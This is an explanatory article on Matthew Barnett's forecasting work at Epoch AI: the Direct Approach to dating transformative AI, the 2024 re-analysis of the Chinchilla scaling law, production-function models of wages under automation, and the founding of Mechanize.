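# Matthew Barnett at Epoch AI, 2022 to 2025: Compute Forecasting and the Economics of Automation

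## What did Matthew Barnett work on at Epoch AI, and which ideas does the work rest on?

Matthew Barnett is an AI forecaster who was a staff researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in artificial intelligence, such as how much computing power developers use to train models and how quickly algorithms improve. There he tried to work out when machines will be able to do most human work, and what will happen to output and wages once they can. In April 2025 he and two colleagues announced Mechanize, a company that aims to bring about that automation.

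Welcome to the Jungle, a jobs site, lists Barnett as a former data scientist at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions about future events. In 2021 he first tried to forecast when models would reach human-level language ability. Language models predict the next piece of a text, and perplexity measures how uncertain those predictions are. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely options. Barnett plotted the perplexities of successive models on several benchmarks, drew a trend line through them and noted when the line crossed estimates of human-level perplexity. He later decided that this method was too simple, because the level he had marked as human turned out to be a lower limit that models approach as they grow but never reach. Taken literally, this would mean that human-level performance requires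 infinite computing power.

To repair this, he looked for a level slightly above the floor that would be good enough in practice. This became the Direct Approach, which derives a date for transformative AI from a scaling law. Transformative AI is AI that, once widely used, would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2024 he and several colleagues re-analysed the Chinchilla law, the scaling law behind that method, and found errors in the published fit. His third line of work was a series of essays and joint papers on how automation would affect output, research and wages.

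### The move to Mechanize

Barnett founded Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, and Ege Erdil, a researcher there. In their announcement of 17 April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said their aim was "the full automation of the economy". The company planned to build simulated workplaces where AI agents learn by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial, error and reward. The simulations would include the untidy parts of a job, such as long projects with no clear mark of success, coordination with other people, and changing priorities when something gets in the way. The founders expected most of the value of AI to come from ordinary labor of this kind rather than from "geniuses in a data center", a view Barnett and Erdil had already defended at Epoch AI.

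Mechanize's founders estimated the potential market for automation from the world's current wages, around $60 trillion a year, of which workers in the United States earn about $18 trillion. Sellers of automation might collect far less, since competition could push the price of machine work well below the wages it replaces. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, Barnett thought that agents able to handle any computer-based job could take 10 to 20 years, while his co-founders said 20 to 30.

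Many people who work on AI safety disliked the announcement. They objected that researchers from a forecasting institute had turned to speeding up the AI development they had been forecasting. Epoch AI had also taken grants from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and critics asked whether donors who thought they were funding the study of a danger had in effect trained a team to speed it up. Some also suspected that Mechanize would use tests that the institute had built.

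Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of Epoch AI who stayed there, replied that its staff held a range of views and that this helped the institute figure out what will happen. He had started it to gather evidence on AI and its risks, and had grown more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. People far more alarmed than he was still relied on Epoch AI's work. The founders argued in their announcement that explosive growth could bring "vast abundance" and much higher living standards, and that the sooner it came, the better.

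The charge of betrayal looks weak against Barnett in particular, because he had been open about his doubts about the usual arguments for AI risk. Neither his openness nor the promise of abundance shows that those doubts are right. One critic argued that people normally gain more from trading with each other than from robbing each other, partly because the other side's labor is valuable. If human labor became worthless while the land and capital people own were still worth a lot, the critic argued, that reason for trade would be gone. A defender of the founders has to explain what would protect people's property in such a world.

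Others found the alarm odd, since startups with huge ambitions are common and mostly fail. Mechanize did narrow its business. It says it sells training environments to the leading AI labs and is concentrating on software engineering for now. According to the Business Insider report that appears in Simplify's *Junior Software Engineer* listing, Google had hired Besiroglu and more than a dozen other employees by September 2026, after talks over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion for the startup's people and technology. Neither side has disclosed the final terms, and Mechanize continues under a new chief executive.

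### Compute, loss and the scaling law

Barnett's forecasts start from compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single operation such as an addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Counting raw operations understates progress, because better algorithms get the same result from fewer of them. Effective compute corrects for this by counting the operations the same result would have taken with the algorithms of a base year. Suppose a model of a certain quality took 10^24 FLOP to train with 2022 methods, and a later method needs only 10^23. A training run of 10^23 FLOP with the later method then counts as 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. A forecaster can state a requirement once, in 2022 terms, and estimate how soon bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms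 will together meet it.

The other half of the forecast is a measure of how good a model is. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Its cross-entropy loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e raised to the power of the loss, which is 4 in this example.

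No model can reduce the loss on real text to zero. After the words "she put the book on the", for example, several continuations are reasonable, and even someone with a perfect knowledge of English couldn't be certain which comes next. The loss is the sum of the text's entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropy is the uncertainty that remains for a reader who knows the true probability of every possible next token. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is the only part that training can reduce.

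A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Barnett used the one that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 along with their model Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which represents the entropy of the text. The term A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. Together they make up the reducible loss. A, B, α and β are positive constants, which researchers find by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs. The exponents α and β determine how fast the penalties fall as N and D grow.

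Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives a size penalty of 0.083 and a data penalty of 0.163, for a total loss of about 1.94. Training compute is roughly six operations per parameter per token, which means that a tenfold increase in both N and D costs a hundred times as much:

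| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10^25 | 0.124 | 1.814 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10^27 | 0.062 | 1.752 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute cuts the gap between the loss and E (1.69) by about half. With enough compute, the loss can get arbitrarily close to E, but it never reaches it. The 2024 re-analysis changed the constants, but the curve keeps this shape as long as they are positive.

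### Output, wages and substitution

For the economic questions Barnett needed a different formula. A production function relates the inputs of an economy, such as workers and machines, to its output. In an essay for Epoch AI on the automation of remote work, he used a standard one with two inputs: R, the workers who do tasks that need only a computer and an internet connection, and N, the workers who do everything else. (Some letters are the same as in the scaling law, but they have nothing to do with each other.)

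Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, and α sets the weight of remote work. The parameter ρ governs how easily one kind of work can replace the other, and economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is below 1, both kinds of work are necessary, and whichever is scarce limits output. When σ is above 1, more of one can make up for less of the other.

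Barnett explained the difference with two episodes from economic history. Farming made up most of the output of many pre-industrial societies. Machines then made food abundant, but people had only limited use for more of it, and agriculture has shrunk to 1 or 2 percent of the American economy. In Britain during the industrial revolution, powered looms and spinning machines made cloth far cheaper to produce, and the textile industry grew into a key part of the economy. If σ is below 1, machines will do an enormous amount of remote work, but it will account for little of the economy's spending, as happened with farming. If σ is above 1, remote work will become a key part of the economy once machines do it, as textiles did.

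In a competitive market, the wage settles at the marginal product of labor, which is the extra output from one more unit of work. This happens because an employer would lose money on the hire by paying more and lose the worker to a rival by paying less.

A small example shows how much hangs on σ. Give both kinds of work equal weight, start with one unit of each and technology at 1, and let AI multiply the remote work by 100 while in-person work stays as it was:

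| After remote work grows 100-fold | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output (1 at the start) | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| Remote work's share of income (50% at the start) | 1% | 91% |
| Wage for a unit of in-person work | up 3.9-fold | up 5.5-fold |
| Wage for a unit of remote work | down by more than 99.9% | down by 45% |

If σ is 0.5, output can at most double, however many digital workers the data centers hold, but if σ is 2, there is no ceiling. In both cases, wages rise for in-person workers, because each of them now has a lot of remote work to combine with, and fall for people who compete directly with the machines.

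The formula also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output. Returns are decreasing if output less than doubles, as when twice as many farmers with twice as many plows work the same land, and increasing if it more than doubles. Barnett reads the historical evidence as favoring increasing returns for the world economy, since a larger population makes more discoveries, which let everyone use resources better. AI systems that did research would then raise output in two ways, as additional workers and by improving the technology that all workers use. The strength of the second effect matters a good deal for wages, because it counteracts the fall in what each further worker adds when the workforce multiplies but land or other resources stay fixed.

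The in-person workers in the example keep their gains only as long as machines can't do in-person work. In his essay on wages, Barnett considers the case where machines can. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can substitute for human workers in all labor tasks, including physical ones. This is a stricter standard than transformative AI, which is defined by the size of its effect, not the range of tasks it can do. Software that did every remote job but no physical work would fall short of AGI, but Barnett still expects that it would more than double the American economy.

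## How does the Direct Approach turn a scaling law into a date for transformative AI?

Before the Direct Approach, the best-known attempt to date transformative AI from compute was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model. Cotra compared training such a system with six quantities from biology, including the computation evolution needed to produce the human brain, and combined the results into a probability distribution for the compute required. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) objected that this distribution spans over 20 orders of magnitude and depends on many free variables. They also found the model hard to test, because models of this type usually forecast only human-level AI, not earlier milestones. They wanted a method that started from the measured scaling of language models and that researchers could first test on simpler tasks.

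### Reading the loss as evidence

Barnett and Besiroglu's central assumption is that indistinguishability implies competence. If no expert can tell a program's mathematics papers from those of mathematicians, the program must be at least as good at writing them as mathematicians are, because any weakness would give it away. The reverse doesn't hold, since a Go program can beat every human player with moves no human would make. Imitating people well enough to fool an expert is therefore sufficient to match them, but it may take more compute than necessary, so the method gives an upper bound on the compute required.

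The Direct Approach connects to scaling laws through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which appears in the Chinchilla law as the reducible loss. The approach considers a judge who reads a text one token at a time to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. At each token, an ideal judge takes the ratio of the probability that a person would have written it to the probability that the model would have. The logarithm of this ratio is the evidence the token provides, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The average of this evidence over human text is the KL divergence. The average over the model's text is a slightly different quantity, but the two are nearly equal in size when the model imitates people closely.

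How long must the judge read? Barnett and Besiroglu took the answer from the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. The judge starts with even odds, adds up the evidence and stops at 90% confidence, when the odds are 9 to 1 one way or the other. Nine times in ten the judge has moved ln 9 toward the truth, and one time in ten ln 9 away from it. The average is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76 nats, which gives

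tokens an ideal judge needs ≈ 1.76 / reducible loss

Wald's test assumes independent samples, but each word in a text depends on the words before it. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treated language as stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics don't change over time and that one long sample is enough to estimate them. They acknowledged that real language only approximately meets these assumptions.

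In the Direct Approach, a model's k-performance is the number of tokens a judge needs to tell its output from a human's. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a chess program from another grandmaster, the program's k-performance is 250. Few games last that long, so the program probably plays at about grandmaster level. Human judges miss much of the evidence that an ideal judge would use, so Barnett and Besiroglu added a slowdown factor. A judge with a slowdown of 50 needs 50 times as many tokens as an ideal judge.

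### A worked example

The figures below are a new calculation with this method, not numbers that Barnett and Besiroglu published. They use the unrounded parameters of the Chinchilla law: E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. (The 2024 re-analysis later changed these and lowered the estimate.)

Chinchilla's training took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. With the law's optimal split between parameters and tokens, this budget gives a reducible loss of about 0.224 nats per token. The table in the previous section has 0.247, and the difference is mostly due to rounding. An ideal judge would need 1.76 / 0.224, or about 8 tokens, to reach 90% confidence. With a slowdown of 50, a human judge would need about 390 tokens, which is a paragraph or two.

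Suppose that transformative AI requires text that a human judge can't distinguish from human writing for 10,000 tokens, the length of a long scientific paper. At a slowdown of 50, an ideal judge would need 200 tokens to tell the difference, so the reducible loss has to fall to 1.76 / 200, or about 0.0088, a 25th of its earlier value. Under the law, the best achievable reducible loss falls as C^−0.155, where C is training compute and the exponent comes from αβ/(α + β). Cutting the loss by a factor of 25 therefore takes over a billion times as much compute, for a total of roughly 7 × 10^32 FLOP.

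Because the exponent is so small, modest changes to the assumptions move the answer a long way:

| Tokens the text must hold up for | Slowdown 10 | Slowdown 50 | Slowdown 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 | 6 × 10^35 FLOP | 2 × 10^31 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10^37 FLOP | 7 × 10^32 FLOP | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 100,000 | 7 × 10^43 FLOP | 2 × 10^39 FLOP | 6 × 10^34 FLOP |

Doubling the required length multiplies the compute by almost 90. Barnett and Besiroglu also used wide ranges for their inputs. Between the 15th and 85th percentiles, their slowdown factor ran from about 10 to 289 and their required length from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens. Under the scaling law, the slowdown range alone covers more than nine orders of magnitude of compute, and the length range covers nearly eleven. The axis on their chart of the result runs from 10^5 to 10^65 FLOP, so their estimate was no narrower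 than Cotra's.

Barnett and Besiroglu's better argument was that experiments could narrow the range. They proposed two, neither of which they had done in 2023. In the first, researchers would show volunteers a text one word at a time and pay them to judge, quickly and with well-calibrated confidence, whether a person or a model wrote it. Comparing the volunteers with an ideal judge would measure the slowdown factor and show whether it stays constant across kinds of text. In the second, researchers would apply the Direct Approach to tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, and check its estimates against the compute that programs needed to master those games.

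### From a requirement to a year

In May 2023 Epoch AI released an interactive model that turns the requirement into a date. It multiplies the money available for the largest training run by the number of operations a dollar buys. For 2023 it used $61 million and 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which comes to about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. It then multiplies the result by the gain from better algorithms to get effective compute. The model runs the projection many times with different random inputs. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of runs in which effective compute has passed the requirement by then.

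In the current version, spending grows by 146% to 246% a year until it approaches a ceiling between 0.0137% and 1.46% of gross world product. Hardware follows a projection for leading graphics chips, plus gains from specializing them for AI. The baseline for algorithmic progress is the rate Erdil and Besiroglu measured in computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude, or about 2.5-fold, a year.

Several other inputs came from an internal poll of Epoch AI's staff:

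- the required k-performance, with an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, anchored to the length of a typical paper (about 5,600)
- the slowdown factor, with a median of 53
- how much faster or slower algorithms improve for transformative models than for computer vision
- the limit on algorithmic gains
- the yearly gain from specialized hardware

The forecast's growth rates came largely from historical data, while its compute requirement came from staff guesses put through the Chinchilla scaling law. Epoch AI then lowered the requirement because the method gives an upper bound, though Epoch thought this bound unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high. It reduced the requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP to five sevenths of its original size on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP became 10^30.

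With its original inputs, the model gave a median arrival year of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050. The revised version gives a median of 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. A change to the spending assumption in October 2023 probably caused much of this shift. Epoch AI had assumed growth of 34% to 91% a year, based on the largest training runs, and switched to the faster trend for all significant runs. Spending takes about five years to rise tenfold at 60% annual growth, but only about two at 200%. The five-sevenths adjustment, from July 2023, also brought the date forward. Two other changes moved the date later. In August 2023 Epoch AI fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a few runs, and in January 2024 it stopped scaling the probabilities as if transformative AI were certain to arrive this century.

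The spending ceiling helps explain why so much of the probability falls before 2030. The middle of the ceiling's range is about $165 billion for a single training run. Starting from $61 million and tripling every year, spending reaches that amount in about seven years, and after that it can grow only as fast as the world economy.

The published description contradicts itself, so anyone reusing a parameter should check the code first. The description gives A as 306, while Hoffmann and colleagues give 406.4. The appendix still centers spending growth on the older figure of 63% a year. Its formula for specialized hardware also takes the larger of two numbers, although the text describes a cap, which requires the smaller.

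Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested how the date responds to the polled inputs, using a version with a median of 2033. Raising the required length tenfold moved the median to 2057. Assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than an ideal judge moved it to 2076.

### What Barnett himself expected

Barnett did not treat the output as his own forecast. When he introduced the Direct Approach, he wrote that the most likely outcome was that it would prove useless for forecasting transformative AI. He published it because he thought the existing models were probably even worse.

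Barnett gave his own estimate in May 2023, in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. He argued that compute is the main driver of progress. Under the Chinchilla law, the need for data grows about half as fast as the need for compute, so he expected compute to be the tighter constraint. He also suspected that much algorithmic progress depends on compute, because researchers need it for experiments and some methods work only at scale. He took the Direct Approach as significant evidence that fewer than 10^35 FLOP, with 2022 algorithms, would be enough to imitate people over the length of a paper. That is far below Cotra's evolution anchor of about 10^41 FLOP. He centered his estimate for transformative AI near 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude.

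Barnett expected transformative AI within 15 years if nothing major got in the way. Once he allowed for regulation, other delays and the chance that his model was wrong, his median was 2045. His most likely year was 2029, and he gave a 47% chance of arrival before 2043 but only about 1% in the first four years. He estimated that even if someone had found the software for AGI in 2023, all the world's AI chips could have run only about 10 million human-equivalent workers.

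In early 2025 Erdil and Barnett compared timelines on an Epoch AI podcast. Barnett expected economic growth to exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row in 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected this in about 35. Barnett's median for 30% growth was 20 years or slightly more, because he was only 70% to 80% sure that even machines as good as humans at everything would cause it. Erdil's timelines were longer because of slow progress in agency, the ability to carry out a long plan and adapt it when circumstances change.

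When Barnett used Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, it kept returning to the same pages, although he thought a language model could probably have explained how to reach the next one. The Direct Approach measures what a model can write, so it may miss this kind of failure.

### Objections and replies

When Barnett presented the method, one critic objected that E has no necessary connection to the entropy of language, because it is the loss that one architecture, trained in one way on one dataset, would reach in the limit. Barnett largely agreed. He replied that a flexible enough family of models would converge on the true entropy, but that real models might not, for instance because they can take in only a limited stretch of text at once.

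This concession matters because the upper bound holds only if E is accurate to the third decimal place. If the true entropy is lower than E by just 0.01 nats, an error of 0.6%, the judge gains at least 0.01 nats from every token, however large the model grows. With a slowdown of 50, the model's k-performance can then never exceed about 8,800 tokens, so it cannot reach the 10,000-token threshold at any compute budget.

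Another objection was that the Chinchilla law describes text from the internet, not science. Barnett answered that the exponents of scaling laws look similar across many kinds of data, even though the other constants differ, and that forecasters could correct for the simpler text by adding, say, two orders of magnitude. This correction is a rule of thumb, and no one had measured a scaling law for scientific reasoning to replace it. Barnett also accepted the further objection that science involves experiments as well as papers. He was trying to predict when models could reason reliably over long stretches of text, and he found it questionable to assume that transformative AI would follow.

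Sempere criticized the slowdown factor in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. He pointed out that a judge who knew about the slowdown could update faster, and that real judges probably also misread some evidence as pointing the wrong way. He still found the approach elegant and recommended publication, on the understanding that it yields a conditional forecast of an upper bound.

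Some recent evidence shows how well people spot machine work, though only for pictures. According to a December 2026 summary on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, American adults correctly identified images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, close to guessing. These figures don't give a slowdown factor because they include no comparison with an ideal judge. They do illustrate an odd feature of the method, which forecasts an earlier date for transformative AI when judges are worse. Barnett and Besiroglu tried to guard against this by allowing the judge tools and unlimited time, but a judge that strong would have a low slowdown factor, which would steeply raise the compute requirement.

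Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, ran the original model with predictions from a 2022 tournament of 80 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 89 experts. Using their forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 for the superforecasters and 65% for the experts. When asked directly, both groups gave much lower estimates: 3.75% for the superforecasters and 16% for the experts.

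Part of this gap comes from the definitions. The survey question was about a year in which world output rises by more than 15%, while the model's date for transformative AI is when there is enough compute to train it. The forecasters also couldn't change the compute requirement set by Epoch AI. Their doubts are therefore about that requirement, or about the step from a trained model to an economic boom.

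Later evidence has favored Epoch AI on the inputs that the tournament's forecasters did supply. Their ranges for algorithmic progress ran from 0.09 to 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, or at most 1.7-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year.

### Training runs since then

The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

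A run of 10^27 FLOP is about 700,000 times smaller than the 7 × 10^32 in the worked example, but that requirement assumes 2022 algorithms. Four years of algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year would make the run worth about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP of effective compute, leaving a gap of roughly 5,000-fold. If training compute and algorithms both kept improving at these rates, the gap would close in about three years. With a slowdown of 10 instead of 50, closing it would take three to four years longer. A slowdown of 250 already looks doubtful, because at that value current runs have passed the thresholds for both 5,600 and 10,000 tokens without an industrial revolution.

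This arithmetic assumes that the compute goes into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and finished tasks whether or not the result resembles human writing. A model can become more capable this way while its loss on human text gets worse, and a judge might recognize its style within a page. Epoch AI does not estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 from their benchmark scores, because the usual relationship between the two may not hold. Size alone has also become a poorer guide to capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

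Barnett and Besiroglu called their figure an upper bound because someone might find a method that needs less compute than imitation, and reinforcement learning may be one. If so, a model could become transformative with far less than 7 × 10^32 FLOP. But the Chinchilla law has no term for reinforcement learning, so forecasters can't use it to work out how much less.

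## What was wrong with the published Chinchilla scaling law?

The estimate of 7 × 10^32 FLOP in the last section depends on five constants that DeepMind published in 2022. Two years later Barnett and three colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce those constants and got different ones. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped before it reached the best fit, and the corrected constants lower the estimate about a hundredfold.

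### Three ways to split a compute budget

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Earlier research by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had favored size. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. To check this, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

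- Training curves: they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- Fixed budgets: they picked nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, spent each on models of many sizes, and fitted a parabola to the losses. The bottom of the parabola marks the best size for that budget.
- Formula: they fitted the scaling law L(N, D) to the final losses of all the runs and calculated the best split from it.

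All three methods contradicted Kaplan and colleagues, because they implied that size and data should grow at about the same rate. If the best model size grows as C^a, where C is compute, the training curves gave a = 0.50, the fixed budgets 0.49 and the formula 0.46. That looks like agreement, but the gap widens with scale. These are the numbers of training tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues calculated for models of different sizes:

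| Parameters | Training curves | Fixed budgets | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 20.0 billion | 27.1 billion |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 26.5 trillion | 94.1 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 292 trillion | 1,426 trillion |

DeepMind chose 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla, in line with the results from training curves and fixed compute budgets. The published formula would have given the model about 40 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. Chinchilla beat Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size trained with the same compute, on nearly every test.

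Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the formula's different answer to their fitting procedure, which gives little weight to outliers and treated many of the smaller runs as outliers. The best model size also seemed to grow more slowly at large budgets, so a fit that gave more weight to the larger runs would favor smaller models. If they were right, the formula might even have been the best guide to very large models. Outsiders needed the losses of the individual runs to check this, and the paper showed them only as colored dots in a figure.

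### Recovering the data from a figure

Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and Josh You (2024) worked from those dots in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Each dot represents one training run, with compute on the horizontal axis, model size on the vertical axis, and loss shown by color. The file stores the figure as drawing instructions, so a program can read the exact coordinates and color of every dot. The team used the axis labels to convert positions into FLOP and parameters, and the color scale beside the plot to convert colors into losses. Compute and model size determine the number of tokens. Because the color scale has only 256 shades, the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01.

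This gave them 245 runs. They dropped five that were trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some of which had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar budgets. They then repeated DeepMind's procedure on the remaining 240. In that procedure, an optimizer adjusts the five constants step by step to bring the predicted losses closer to the observed ones. It does this from 4,500 starting points, and the best result becomes the fit.

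| | DeepMind's fit | 2024 refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 | |

The changes in E and β, each about four standard errors, matter more than the fivefold increase in B. B and β can rise together and leave the data penalty almost unchanged over the range of the experiments, so the standard error of B is large and its increase means little by itself.

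The two fits differ mainly in how they divide the loss between irreducible and reducible parts. For a model trained on 70 billion tokens, DeepMind's constants give an irreducible loss of 1.69 and a data penalty of 0.33. The refit gives 1.82 and 0.22. The sums are almost the same, 2.03 and 2.04, so the choice of fit would matter little to a developer predicting the loss of such a model. The Direct Approach uses only the reducible part, so the choice affects it much more.

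The refit also removed the conflict between the three methods. It implies a = 0.51, close to the results from the training curves and fixed budgets, and about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla. But for training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their fit.

### Why the original fit went wrong

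One clue was that DeepMind's results were too precise. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an 80% confidence interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455, a width of 0.001. Besiroglu and colleagues used 240 runs and got an interval about 0.05 wide, or about 50 times as wide. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval 50 times narrower would take 50² = 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000. DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

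In the first version of the replication, from April 2024, the team could only guess at the reason. They considered a plotting error and the possibility that DeepMind had included losses from partway through training, though they thought the second unlikely. They gave two causes in a revised version.

The smaller problem was rounding. The paper prints β as 0.28, while its source file has 0.2849. For a model trained on 70 billion tokens, rounding makes the data penalty 13% too large, because 70 billion raised to the power 0.0049 is 1.13. This adds about 0.04 to the model's predicted loss. Rounding caused most of the poor fit that the team first reported, so part of their original criticism was about how DeepMind had printed the law. Even with the unrounded constants, DeepMind's fit was significantly worse than theirs.

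The more serious problem was that the optimizer stopped before it had found the best constants. It stops when the expected improvement from further steps is too small, and DeepMind had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the original researchers, confirmed that the optimizer had stopped early.

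Stopping early also explains the narrow interval. DeepMind estimated its uncertainty by refitting the law to 100 random subsets of the data. If each of those fits also stopped early, the constants would move too little to reflect how much the subsets differ. A fit that ran to completion agreed with the other methods, so DeepMind's explanation about outliers and curvature was no longer needed.

The error didn't affect Chinchilla, because DeepMind hadn't relied on the formula to choose the model's size. It mattered more to people who used the constants directly, including Barnett and Besiroglu in the Direct Approach and theorists trying to explain scaling laws.

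### The effect on the Direct Approach

The following figures are a new calculation, not one published by Besiroglu and colleagues. They repeat the 10,000-token example from the last section, with a slowdown factor of 50.

At Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, the refit gives a reducible loss of about 0.157 with the best split, compared with 0.224 before. The target is still 0.0088 because it depends on the judge, not the scaling law. The reducible loss therefore has to fall by a factor of 18 instead of 25, and it falls faster with compute, as C^−0.178 instead of C^−0.155. That requires about 6 × 10^30 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the earlier figure. The smaller gap and the faster decline each account for about a factor of ten.

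| Slowdown factor | DeepMind's fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 10^37 FLOP | 5 × 10^34 FLOP |
| 50 | 7 × 10^32 FLOP | 6 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 250 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 7 × 10^26 FLOP |

Convergence Analysis also noted that correcting the law shortens the timelines. By the last section's estimate, the largest training run of 2026 was about 5,000 times too small after accounting for better algorithms. With the corrected law, it is about 40 times too small. If compute and algorithms keep improving at the same rates, that gap closes in a little over a year instead of three.

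The 6 × 10^30 figure is itself uncertain, however. The largest of DeepMind's fixed budgets was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so the calculation extends the curve by a factor of two billion, and small choices about the data have large effects. Besiroglu and colleagues had dropped five of the 245 runs. When they kept those five, E rose to 1.89 and β to 0.452, which lowers the requirement 15-fold, to about 4 × 10^29 FLOP.

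A more basic problem is that the standard error of E, 0.03, is more than three times the reducible loss that the forecast is meant to locate. DeepMind's constants placed the 10,000-token threshold at a total loss of 1.702, which is impossible according to the refit, which puts the minimum for any model at 1.817.

### Later checks

The replication also had errors. Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a blog post, repeated the extraction from the original file and got the same compute values but model sizes that differed by about 10%. Besiroglu and Erdil replied that a reference line the blogger had read as 40 billion parameters was at about 39.5 billion, and a second plot in the same figure confirmed this. That explained the 10% difference, but some of their axis positions were still wrong because they had misjudged the height of the label text. With corrected positions, Shape of Code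 got E = 1.80, α = 0.33 and the same β of 0.37. None of the constants moved by much more than its standard error, so the case against DeepMind's fit still holds.

The refit's agreement with DeepMind's other methods is weaker evidence than it first seemed. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that the fixed-budget method can give wrong answers even on noiseless data, because it fits a parabola to a curve of loss against model size that isn't one. On data from Meta's Llama 3, the method recommended about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the formula, an error equivalent to wasting 6.5% of the training compute. They recommend fitting the formula directly, with a more careful optimizer. The agreement is still some evidence for the refit, because one source of the bias disappears when α and β are equal, as they nearly are in the refit.

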